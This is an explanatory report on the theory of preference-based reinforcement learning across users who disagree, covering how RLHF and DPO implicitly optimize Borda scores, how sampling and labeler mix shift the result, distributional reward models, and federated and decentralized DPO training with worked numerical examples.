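# Preference-based reinforcement learning across heterogeneous users: the theory of aggregating conflicting preferences

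## The problem: one policy, many users, scattered comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system from people's choices between pairs of its behaviours. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that awards points, and the system learns to collect as many as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear how. Yet almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Developers of language models rely on the same ability when they ask a person to choose between two answers to a prompt.

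These methods were developed as if a single person judged every comparison. But the systems they train serve many people who want different things, and each person may supply only one or two comparisons. Sometimes those comparisons are not allowed to leave the phone or hospital where they were collected. The theory of preference-based learning across heterogeneous users concerns what a system learns under these conditions and whom the result serves.

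### From a pair of routes to a policy

At every junction, a navigation assistant faces a situation (the car's position, the hour, the traffic) and takes an action (left, right, straight on). It chooses the action using a rule called its policy. This rule is usually probabilistic, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions over a whole drive. The assistant shows a driver two routes to the same destination, the driver picks one, and the app stores both routes and records which one was chosen. The assistant has to use many such comparisons to work out which routes to propose.

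Two kinds of driver use it. Commuters want to arrive early. Quiet drivers, who may be nervous or have a carsick child in the back, want to keep away from lorries. The table gives invented figures for each group's utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how well a route serves the driver.

| Group | Share of drivers | Motorway | Back roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 60% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Quiet drivers | 40% | 0 | 1 |

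People do not choose with perfect consistency, and the usual description of their inconsistency is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two options x and y, and a user whose utility is u,

P(x preferred to y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The options may be two trajectories or two answers to one prompt. The number β, called choice sharpness, measures how reliably a user's choices follow their utilities. At β = 0 the user chooses at random with equal odds, and as β grows without limit the user always picks the option with the higher utility. Suppose a commuter has β = 4 and the motorway's utility is 0.5 higher than that of the back roads. The formula gives σ(4 × 0.5) = σ(2) = 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 0.88, so the commuter picks the motorway in about 88 of 100 such choices. A narrower gap would bring that number closer to 50, so under this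 model how often a user picks an option indicates how strongly they prefer it.

*PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from preferences over pieces of behaviour, uses short segments of fixed length because long trajectories are hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues had used even shorter clips, of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough to train most of the simulated robots and Atari players in the study. The model applied the Bradley–Terry formula to each clip's total predicted reward. Contractors could also mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case the pair was excluded.

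Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns stored choices into a policy in two stages. It starts with a reward model, a function r that gives each option a score. The developer fits r by minimizing

−Σ log σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻))

over all stored pairs, where x⁺ is the option the person chose and x⁻ the one they rejected. The sum shrinks as the chosen options score further above the rejected ones. Only differences between scores enter it. Adding ten points to every option changes nothing, and, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, pairwise data can therefore never fix the absolute level of a reward. If a single user made all the choices, r estimates β times that user's utility, up to a constant.

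In the other stage the developer trains the policy to score well. Pushing the score as high as it will go is risky, because a reward model is accurate only for behaviour like the behaviour people compared, and a policy that wanders far from it can find options with high scores and little merit. So training begins from a reference policy π_ref, the policy as it stood before preference training, and penalizes departures from it. For a given situation the objective is

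maximize E[r(x)] − λ · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over options x that π produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) measures how far the new policy has moved. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on options that π_ref rarely produces. The penalty strength λ sets the price of moving.

This objective has an exact solution:

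π(x) = π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy proposes motorway and back roads equally often, and the motorway's score is higher by 0.2. With λ = 1 the trained policy proposes the motorway 55% of the time. With λ = 0.1 the share is 88%, at a KL divergence of about 0.33, and with λ = 0.02 the back roads all but disappear. A weak penalty can thus turn a small difference in score into a near-certain choice, which matters a good deal when the score itself is a compromise between people who disagree. Some theorists replace the penalty with a hard limit and allow only policies whose divergence from π_ref stays below a fixed bound. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adopt the hard limit in order to compare training methods on equal terms, and they show that the two formulations are equivalent.

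Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x) = λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + λ log Z. The awkward constant Z is the same for every option in a given situation, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the loss for the reward model leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

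L(π) = −average of log σ( λ log(π(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺)) − λ log(π(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻)) ).

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of chosen options relative to rejected ones, with both measured against the reference policy. For a whole drive, log π(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions at each junction. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model, but it still assumes a single scorer because it fits the same Bradley–Terry model, with the reward written in terms of the policy.

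Papers use different symbols for the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues write β, Liu, Shi and Sun write τ, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write β for its inverse, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. In this report, λ is always penalty strength and β is always choice sharpness. Much of the theory covers one situation at a time and leaves out how well a model predicts preferences in situations where nobody compared anything.

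### Disagreement and noise

With more than one user, the basic quantity is the win rate of x against y, the share of the population's comparisons between the two that x wins. A quiet driver with β = 4 picks the motorway only 2% of the time. Quiet drivers make up 40% of the population and the other 60% pick the motorway 88% of the time, so its overall win rate is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 54%.

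A win rate near one half is hard to interpret. Every driver may find the two routes equally good and answer at random. Half of them may always want the motorway while the other half never do. Or the drivers may be unable to compare the routes, and pick at random because the app offers only two buttons. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices fit all of these populations equally well, however many choices there are. Yet the populations call for different treatment. Random error averages out, but two opposed halves may need two policies or an openly chosen compromise. If people cannot compare the options, it may be better to ask them something else.

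Asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. If drivers are indifferent, one driver's two answers differ half the time, as often as the answers of two different drivers. If drivers are sharply divided, two drivers' answers still differ half the time, but each driver gives the same answer both times. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these two rates measures the lasting disagreement, provided that the second answer is a fresh judgement and not the first one repeated from memory for consistency. Some drivers can't compare the options and pick one at random because they have to choose. Repetition can't distinguish their answers from other noise, so the app also needs an "I can't say" button.

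Research on preference learning has often assumed that there is one correct answer beneath the disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) trains simulated robots using a hundred disagreeing annotators. These annotators were computer scripts that all judged by the same true reward, but differed in how strongly differences in reward affected their choices, how much they discounted later rewards, how often they slipped and how readily they declared a tie. Smoothing away disagreement is right in that set-up because the annotators share a true reward, but it would be wrong for the commuters and the quiet drivers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or slips, and as signal when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience.

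A dataset can show disagreement over a pair of answers only if more than one annotator compares them, as in two datasets that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs and lets them declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators for each of about 12,000 pairs.

### How comparisons come to be scattered

Preference data can be fragmented in several senses, and each one obstructs something different.

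A user may supply very few comparisons. If a driver compared every pair of routes many hundreds of times, and the Bradley–Terry model held, the frequencies would reveal the driver's utilities up to a constant. But a single answer shows only that one route seemed better than another on one occasion. Gölz and colleagues build their theory for users who may give as little as one comparison. Inferring what such a user prefers means using evidence from other users who seem similar, with almost no data to show that they are.

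Comparisons may also arrive without user labels, so that two choices by the same commuter look just like two choices by strangers. This loses information even if every driver answered twenty questions, because the pattern across one person's answers would show that the population contains both commuters and quiet drivers. When unlabelled users give one comparison each, Gölz and colleagues see no hope of sorting them into groups and fitting a reward to each group. More data of the same sort does not help, because populations with quite different preferences can produce identical records, and no estimator can then tell the populations apart.

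Finally, privacy law, rules on where data may be stored, or a lack of infrastructure can prevent anyone from collecting the comparisons in one place. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) describes a doctor in one hospital rating two treatment recommendations, a phone user judging two answers from an assistant, and a driver rating two navigation suggestions. In this setting, each hospital or phone acts as a client, which keeps its comparisons and shares only model updates, either with a central server (federated training) or with its neighbours in a network (decentralized training). This makes optimization harder because, between exchanges, each client's copy of the model moves toward what its own users want. The copies drift apart, and bringing them back together requires more communication.

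A phone usually has one user, so the device roughly identifies who made its comparisons, but it holds few of them. A hospital may hold thousands of comparisons with no record of which doctor made each one. Solving the optimization problem does not solve the other two problems, because perfect training across clients, with each client weighted by its number of comparisons, yields exactly the model that a developer would have got by pooling the data.

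### What it means for a group to prefer something

Even when the win rates are known for every pair of options, there is more than one way to define the best option. One is to choose the option with the highest Borda score, which is its average win rate against the options it is compared with. Another is to choose the Condorcet winner, if there is one, which is the option that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet debated these ideas in eighteenth-century France, and the dispute is still open.

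The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, which makes C the Condorcet winner. Candidate B loses to C but beats A by 13 to 8 and D by 21 to 0. B's win rate averaged over its three contests is 70%, compared with 60% for C, so B has the higher Borda score. The results differ because the Borda score depends on the size of each win or loss, while a Condorcet winner only needs a majority in every contest. This matters for machine learning because a pooled fit, one reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons as if a single person had made them, ranks options by Borda score when data are plentiful and the model can assign each option any reward.

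A Condorcet winner does not always exist. If the navigation example had a third route, the ring road, three groups of equal size might rank the routes as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Motorway | Ring road | Back roads |
| One third | Ring road | Back roads | Motorway |
| One third | Back roads | Motorway | Ring road |

Two thirds of the drivers prefer the motorway to the ring road, two thirds prefer the ring road to the back roads, and two thirds prefer the back roads to the motorway. Each driver's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No reward model can reproduce this cycle, because some option must have the highest score, possibly tied, and a majority prefers another option to it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove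 this and its converse, that some reward model reproduces the majority's preferences whenever there is no cycle. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mixture of options that no permitted rival beats on average.

All these measures count choices, whereas average utility is the mean benefit users get from an option. With the two groups of drivers from before, the motorway's average utility is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54, and the back roads' is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. The motorway wins 54% of comparisons and is the Condorcet winner of the pair, yet the back roads give drivers more benefit on average, because the quiet drivers lose more on the motorway than the commuters gain. To compare these averages, we must assume that a utility of 0.5 for one driver is worth the same as 0.5 for another, which we cannot establish from choices between pairs of routes.

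### Estimating, weighing and computing

The rest of this report deals with three questions that work on preference learning often treats as one. The first is how to estimate what users want, meaning which utilities lie behind the recorded choices and in what proportions. Estimation is hard because records are short and labels are missing, but asking more or better questions can help.

Weighing is the problem of combining the users' wishes into one policy. Even with a complete and accurate table of every driver's utilities, somebody would still have to decide whether a large loss to 40% of the drivers outweighs a smaller gain to the other 60%, or whether neither group should fall below some minimum. Halpern and colleagues stress that anyone who fits a single reward to people who truly disagree makes such a decision implicitly, while treating the task as statistical estimation.

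The computation question is how to reach the chosen policy when the comparisons sit on many machines. The choice of method can also determine how much each client counts, although this looks like the purely technical question of the three. In Jiang's federated version, the server typically weights each client by its number of comparisons, so a city with 9,000 counts nine times as much as a village with 1,000. In the decentralized version, the objective weights every client equally, so the village counts as much as the city. Switching from a server to a peer-to-peer network can therefore change whose roads the assistant recommends.

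## What a single model fitted to everyone's comparisons optimizes

The link between a pooled fit and the Borda score follows from the loss if the developer draws the two options in each pair independently.

### From the loss to the Borda score

Take a single situation. The developer forms each pair by drawing two options independently from a distribution μ, so μ(y) is the chance of drawing y. Write p(x≻y) for the win rate of x against y among the people who supply the labels, and set p(x≻x) to one half. With unlimited data, the loss for the reward model becomes

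L(r) = −Σ_x Σ_y μ(x) μ(y) p(x≻y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. The derivative with respect to r(x) is μ(x) Σ_y μ(y) [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x≻y)], so every option x satisfies

Σ_y μ(y) p(x≻y) = Σ_y μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is the Borda score of x, its average win rate against an opponent drawn from μ. The right side is the average win rate the fitted model predicts for x. If we replace r(x) with a variable t, the right side becomes Σ_y μ(y) σ(t − r(y)), which increases with t and is the same function for every option. So one option has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

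Halpern and colleagues give this short proof for any μ and trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking the players in a tournament. Zermelo, and later Bradley and Terry, assumed that a single set of strengths had generated all the results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF and to populations that disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. They also allow a small penalty on large scores, because the score of an option that won every comparison would otherwise grow without limit. The penalty doesn't change the order of the options.

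The same result holds for DPO, because its loss is the one above with r(x) = λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)). If the policy can assign any probabilities in each situation, this r can take any values up to a constant, so both methods have the same minimum, as Gölz and colleagues show. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the ratio π(x)/π_ref(x) ranks options by Borda score. Only the ratio follows this ranking, so an option with the highest score can remain rare if the reference policy hardly ever produces it. A less flexible policy or reward model can't set r independently for each option, and the ranking can then fail even where all users agree, as the section on voting requirements explains.

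### A majority favourite that loses

Suppose 60% of users rank three options in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each user always picks the option they rank higher, and all pairs appear equally often.

| Option | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has the higher Borda score because it wins every comparison with C.

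Solving the equations for this population gives scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time (the true rate is 40%), A beats C 78% of the time (truly 60%) and B beats C 82% of the time (truly 100%). Each prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each option, so its average win rate is exactly right. If the reference policy produces the three options equally often and λ = 0.1, the trained policy produces B about 95% of the time, although most users prefer A to B.

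This result reverses if the developer collects several votes on each pair and keeps only the majority's verdict. Many developers do this, treating the minority votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model fitted to such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins one, so A comes first.

### Who labels and what they compare

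The win rates in the equation are calculated from the labels, so a group that supplies more labels has more influence on them. For example, two equally large groups of drivers might each prefer their own route 80% of the time. If both groups label equally often, each route wins 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of comparisons and the two scores are equal. If one group supplies three times as many labels as the other, its route wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, and the fitted scores differ by log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. With a neutral reference policy, the assistant then proposes that route 65% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.1.

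A developer can restore the balance by weighting, but only if the records show which group each label came from.

The result depends just as much on which options are compared. In the 60/40 example, A's Borda score minus B's is 0.1 − 0.5μ(C), where μ(C) is C's share of the options drawn. B scores higher if that share is more than a fifth, and A does if it is less. The winner between A and B therefore depends on how often C is drawn, even though nobody ranks C first. Sampling from a language model can easily skew these shares unintentionally, because models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. If a sample held three wordings of A, three of B and one of C, C's share would be one seventh and A would win. With one wording of each, C's share would be one third and B would win.

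Shirali and colleagues show how small a change can be enough. Their example has two equally common types of user and three answers.

| Answer | Utility for the first type | Utility for the second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answers 1 and 2 appear equally often in the comparisons. DPO favours answer 2, which has the highest average utility, when answer 3 makes up 2% of the options drawn, but it favours answer 1 when answer 3 makes up 4%. Such a small change reverses the result because answers 1 and 2 are almost tied in direct comparison. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the effect, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. The result also depends on β, the sharpness of users' choices. If all three answers appear equally often, halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes DPO favour answer 2 instead of answer 1, even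 though users' utilities are unchanged.

The same study applies the calculation to a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues split the respondents by political leaning and estimated from each group's answers how much it valued each of the four possible replies. With uniform sampling, the third reply on the scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely" has the highest Borda score, though every group ranks it second or third. "Not at all likely" has the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between replies is enough to change which one has the highest Borda score. The survey shows that realistic patterns of opinion can produce these reversals, but it can't show how often they happen in preference training, because respondents were describing their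 own plans rather than comparing outputs that everyone would have to share.

### Pairs drawn in a correlated way

Developers do not always draw the two answers in a pair independently. They may compare each new answer with the current best one, or favor closely matched pairs. Gölz and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between the answers of two language models. The leaderboard deliberately shows answers from new and highly ranked models more often.

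Let w(x, y) be how often the pair x and y appears. The condition for the minimum becomes

Σ_y w(x, y) [p(x≻y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))] = 0 for every option x.

The model still reproduces each option's average win rate against its own opponents. But the opponents now differ between options, so these averages are no longer comparable. A football club that plays only weak sides may win most of its matches without being the best club in the league. The fit corrects for opponents' strength and recovers the right order when everyone shares the same utilities, but when people disagree there is no single scale of strength to correct for. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to this case, and they show that the loss of average utility can then grow without bound.

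In the 60/40 example, A gets the highest score if comparisons of A with B are more than twice as common as those of each other pair. If A–B comparisons make up only 5% of the data and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the fitted model predicts that B beats A 90% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Fitting the common pairs more closely makes the model less accurate on the rare one. This is a problem whenever the trained policy has to choose between two options that people seldom compared directly.

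### Why the Borda score differs from average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the Borda score and average utility with a case where each user always picks the option with the higher utility and all options appear equally often. An option's Borda score is then its average percentile, which is the share of options a user likes less, averaged over users, with ties counting half. The Borda score therefore depends only on how each user ranks the options, while average utility depends on how much each user gains from them.

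In their hypothetical example, a company trains an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it can determine whether poorer students can afford college. Each customer's preference counts equally, however much is at stake, so the assistant learns to leave the information out.

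Bradley–Terry users' choices partly reveal how strong their preferences are, but the sigmoid flattens out as the utility gap grows. In the previous section's example, the quiet drivers' utility gap is twice the commuters', yet they pick their preferred route only ten percentage points more often (98% versus 88%).

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled fit still ranks options by average utility if users' deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. Disagreement is then equally wide for every option. A polarizing option violates the shared-distribution assumption, and the pooled fit can then misrank options even when most users prefer the option with the higher average utility in every pair. In their example, 60% of users value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option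 b is valued at 3 by 90% of users and at 1 by the others, and everyone values option c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and option a wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. The pooled fit still puts b first, because b has a Borda score of 0.60 and a has 0.57.

Shirali and colleagues call a related effect "mediocrity promotion". For example, a third of users might strongly prefer long summaries (utility 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third prefer short ones just as strongly, and a third slightly prefer medium. Medium then has the highest Borda score, even though its average utility is 1, compared with 1.33 for both short and long. But it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, which gives a score gap of about 0.013. With a neutral reference policy and λ = 1, this gap has almost no effect on the policy. λ has to fall to about 0.01 before the policy writes medium summaries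 64% of the time.

### Learning a distribution of scores

A single score can't show whether users agree about an option. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose distributional preference learning, in which the model learns a distribution of scores for each option. In the simpler version, option x has a mean m(x) and a spread s(x), and x beats y with probability

Φ( (m(x) − m(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²) ),

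where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A second version, called categorical, divides each option's probability among ten evenly spaced score levels. In both versions, the spread represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as more comparisons arrive.

The first test used artificial options placed along a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its position. From 0.8 upwards, it is either twice the position or zero, with equal probability. The average utility therefore equals the position throughout and is highest at 1. The Borda score, however, drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, where disagreement begins. The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda score, while the distributional model correctly showed wide spreads above 0.8.

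Their main experiment, from 2023, used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For some conversations, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest of two responses, and for others the less harmful one. Mixing the two kinds of label did not create hidden context at first, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the prompt revealed which standard applied. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 and the human annotators used the same standard, they agreed on 63% of pairs, similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators in the original project.

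The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, as a reward model on each kind of label separately and on both together. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. For harmless prompts, they measured how often its scores matched people's judgments of which answer was more helpful.

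| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

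The cautious versions judge an answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean. The distributional models also revealed the mixture, though they were given no information about it. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but 53% for the two combined. The categorical version showed the same pattern at lower values (63%, 53% and 41%).

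The safety improvement came from penalizing answers on which the labels conflict, not from learning the distribution alone. Judged by their means, both distributional models gave harmful answers the higher score more often than the standard model did. The penalty is sensible when one side of the conflict is about harm. On matters of taste, it would let a small group that hates an option block it for everyone else. The method also learns a separate distribution for each option, so it doesn't record that the people who dislike the motorway are the ones who like the back roads. And it counts ordinary inconsistency as hidden context, so a wide spread need not reflect lasting disagreement. The experiment tested small reward models from 2023 and did not train assistants with them, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

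### Whether the Borda score is a reasonable target

The main argument in its favour is that the result is broadly acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly opposes. In the 60/40 example, everyone ranks B first or second, whereas 40% of users rank A last, so someone who has to pick one option for all of them could reasonably choose B. The method is also simple, since it doesn't need to know who made each comparison and works even if each person makes only one.

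Another argument for Borda is that pairwise data limit which rules a developer can use. Many voting rules give points for each place in a voter's ranking, and some give a large bonus for first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules of this kind, only those equivalent to Borda can be calculated from win rates alone. Suppose one pair of voters ranks the options b, a, c and c, a, b, and another pair ranks them a, b, c and c, b, a. Every pairwise contest is tied in both cases, but a has a first place only in the second, so win rates can't show whether a earned a first-place bonus. A developer with only win rates could still use a rule based on majority contests, such as Copeland's. Average utility is not an easy alternative either, because comparisons generally don't identify it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences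 could be dangerous.

Critics of the Borda rule object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Preference training adds a further difficulty, because the argument from acceptability depends on the list of options. Unlike in an election, where the options are the candidates standing, the developer's sampling method decides which options appear and how often. B's advantage over A comes entirely from its wins over C. If the assistant would never propose C, those wins are a poor reason to give 60% of users their second choice.

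Drawing the compared options from the reference policy would at least weight each opponent by how often that policy produces it. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF can cause an exponential loss of average utility, but their proof relies on a large mismatch between the distribution of compared options and the reference policy. They leave open how large the loss can be when the two are the same.

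## Training when the comparisons cannot be brought together

A developer can compute the pooled fit without collecting the data in one place. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so each client, such as a phone or hospital, can compute its own part and send in the result. If every client reported after every step, training would give the same result as on a single machine. But each report requires sending the model's parameters over a network, so clients usually take several steps on their own before reconciling their copies of the model, and this can change the resulting policy.

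### One round of federated DPO

*OpenFedLLM* (2024), a framework for training language models on private data, used the name FedDPO for DPO on comparisons that stay with the clients. Jiang uses the same name and adds a theory of how fast the training converges. There are N clients, client i holds n_i comparisons, and a server holds the policy's parameter vector θ. Each round of training has four steps.

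1. The server selects S of the N clients and broadcasts θ to them.
2. Each selected client copies θ and takes E local steps. In each step it draws a small batch of its own comparisons, computes the gradient g of the DPO loss on that batch, and subtracts ηg from its copy. The number η is the step size.
3. Each client uploads its changed copy and keeps its comparisons.
4. The server replaces θ with a weighted average of the uploads, typically in proportion to the number of comparisons each selected client holds.

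For a single comparison, the gradient is

−λ σ(−m) [∇log π(x⁺) − ∇log π(x⁻)],

where the margin m is the difference inside σ in the DPO loss. The factor σ(−m) is close to 1 while the policy still has the pair in the wrong order, and it falls toward 0 once the order is clearly right. Each client therefore works hardest on the comparisons where the current policy disagrees with its users.

Write F_i(θ) for the average DPO loss over client i's comparisons and n for the total number of comparisons. The server is trying to minimize

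F(θ) = Σ_i (n_i/n) F_i(θ).

F_i is a sum divided by n_i, so the n_i cancels and F is the pooled DPO loss, which leads to the Borda ranking under the conditions given earlier. Splitting training between clients does not determine whose preferences should count.

Selecting only some of the clients can change the weights by accident. The city with 9,000 comparisons gets nine times the weight of the village with 1,000 only if both take part in every round. If the server instead picks one of them at random each round, that client's upload gets a weight of one whatever the client's size, so the city and the village have equal influence on average. Jiang's proof avoids this problem by giving all selected clients equal weight, which matches the data-weighted loss only when clients hold equal amounts of data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*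 treats the weighting as a choice to test, and compares minimum, maximum and average rules with one that adapts to how well each group has fared so far.

### Exchanging updates with neighbours

Jiang's decentralized version, DecDPO, has no server. The clients form a connected network, and each holds its own copy θ_i. In every round, client i replaces its copy with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' copies, Σ_j W_ij θ_j, and then subtracts η times the gradient computed from its own comparisons. The weights W_ij form a symmetric matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one, so the averaging step brings the individual copies closer to their mean without changing the mean itself.

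How much closer depends on the network. Jiang measures it by

ρ = ‖W − (1/N)11ᵀ‖,

where 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones and the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Each mixing step multiplies the clients' distance from their average by at most ρ. In a complete network, where everyone averages with everyone, ρ is 0 and one exchange removes all disagreement. For five clients in a ring, each giving a third of the weight to itself and to either neighbour, ρ is about 0.54. For five in a line it is about 0.87. Ten exchanges without any training in between would shrink the disagreement to at most 0.2% of its starting size in the ring and 25% in the line.

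A federated round requires one trip to the server and back for each selected client. In a decentralized round, traffic grows with the number of neighbours, so the dense networks that mix fastest also generate the most traffic.

### How solitary steps move the compromise

Client drift is the movement of each copy toward its own client's optimum between exchanges. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a study. The policy has a single parameter θ, and two equally weighted clients have the losses

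F_1(θ) = ½(θ − 1)² and F_2(θ) = (3/2)(θ + 1)².

The first client's loss is smallest at θ = 1 and the second's at θ = −1, but the second's rises three times as steeply away from its minimum. The sum of the losses is smallest at θ = −0.5, which is closer to the second client's optimum.

With a step size of 0.1, one local step multiplies the first client's distance from its optimum by 0.9 and the second's by 0.7. After E steps from a common start the factors are a = 0.9^E and b = 0.7^E. Averaging the two copies gives a new common start, and the process settles where the average equals the old start, at

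θ = (b − a)/(2 − a − b).

| Local steps per round | Settles at | First client's loss | Second client's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.500 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 1.002 | 0.512 | 1.514 |
| 10 | −0.20 | 0.717 | 0.966 | 1.683 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 2.000 |

One local step per round finds the joint optimum. With ten steps, training settles at about −0.20, and further rounds do not help because the clients' updates cancel when averaged. With very many steps, each client reaches its own optimum before each exchange, so the server averages the two optima and loses the information that the second client had more at stake. The communication schedule has moved the compromise toward the first client, though no one chose that on grounds of fairness or welfare.

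Smaller steps reduce the effect. With ten local steps of size 0.01, training settles at −0.47, but each round makes about a tenth of the progress, so the clients have to communicate far more often.

### What the convergence bounds contain

Jiang measures disagreement between clients by the gradient diversity κ², an upper limit on

(1/N) Σ_i ‖∇F(θ) − ∇F_i(θ)‖²

that has to hold at every θ. In the illustration, the clients' gradients at the joint optimum are −1.5 and 1.5. They cancel on average, yet the diversity there is 2.25. It would be zero if the clients' gradients agreed.

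Two more constants describe the difficulty of the problem. The smoothness constant L limits how quickly gradients change: moving the parameters by a distance d changes a client's gradient by at most Ld. The noise level ζ² limits the mean squared error from using a small batch in place of all the client's comparisons. For policies whose log-odds are linear in θ, Jiang derives

L = (λ²C + 2λ)s²H and ζ² = 4λ²C s²H.

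Here H is the horizon, the number of actions in a trajectory, s² is an upper bound on the mean squared length of ∇log π for one action, and C ≥ 1 allows for correlation between the actions. L and ζ² depend on H because the log-probability of a whole drive is a sum over its junctions, and so is its gradient. If the gradient terms are nearly uncorrelated, the mean squared length of their sum grows in proportion to H. A drive with 100 junctions has ten times the L and ζ² of a drive with ten, and the largest step size the theory permits is a tenth as large.

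This proportionality may not hold for DPO. Jiang assumes the weak correlation for trajectories that the current policy generates, but DPO trains on recorded ones. If recorded drives depart from the current policy in the same direction at every junction, the terms add up instead of partly cancelling, and the squared length of their sum can grow with H².

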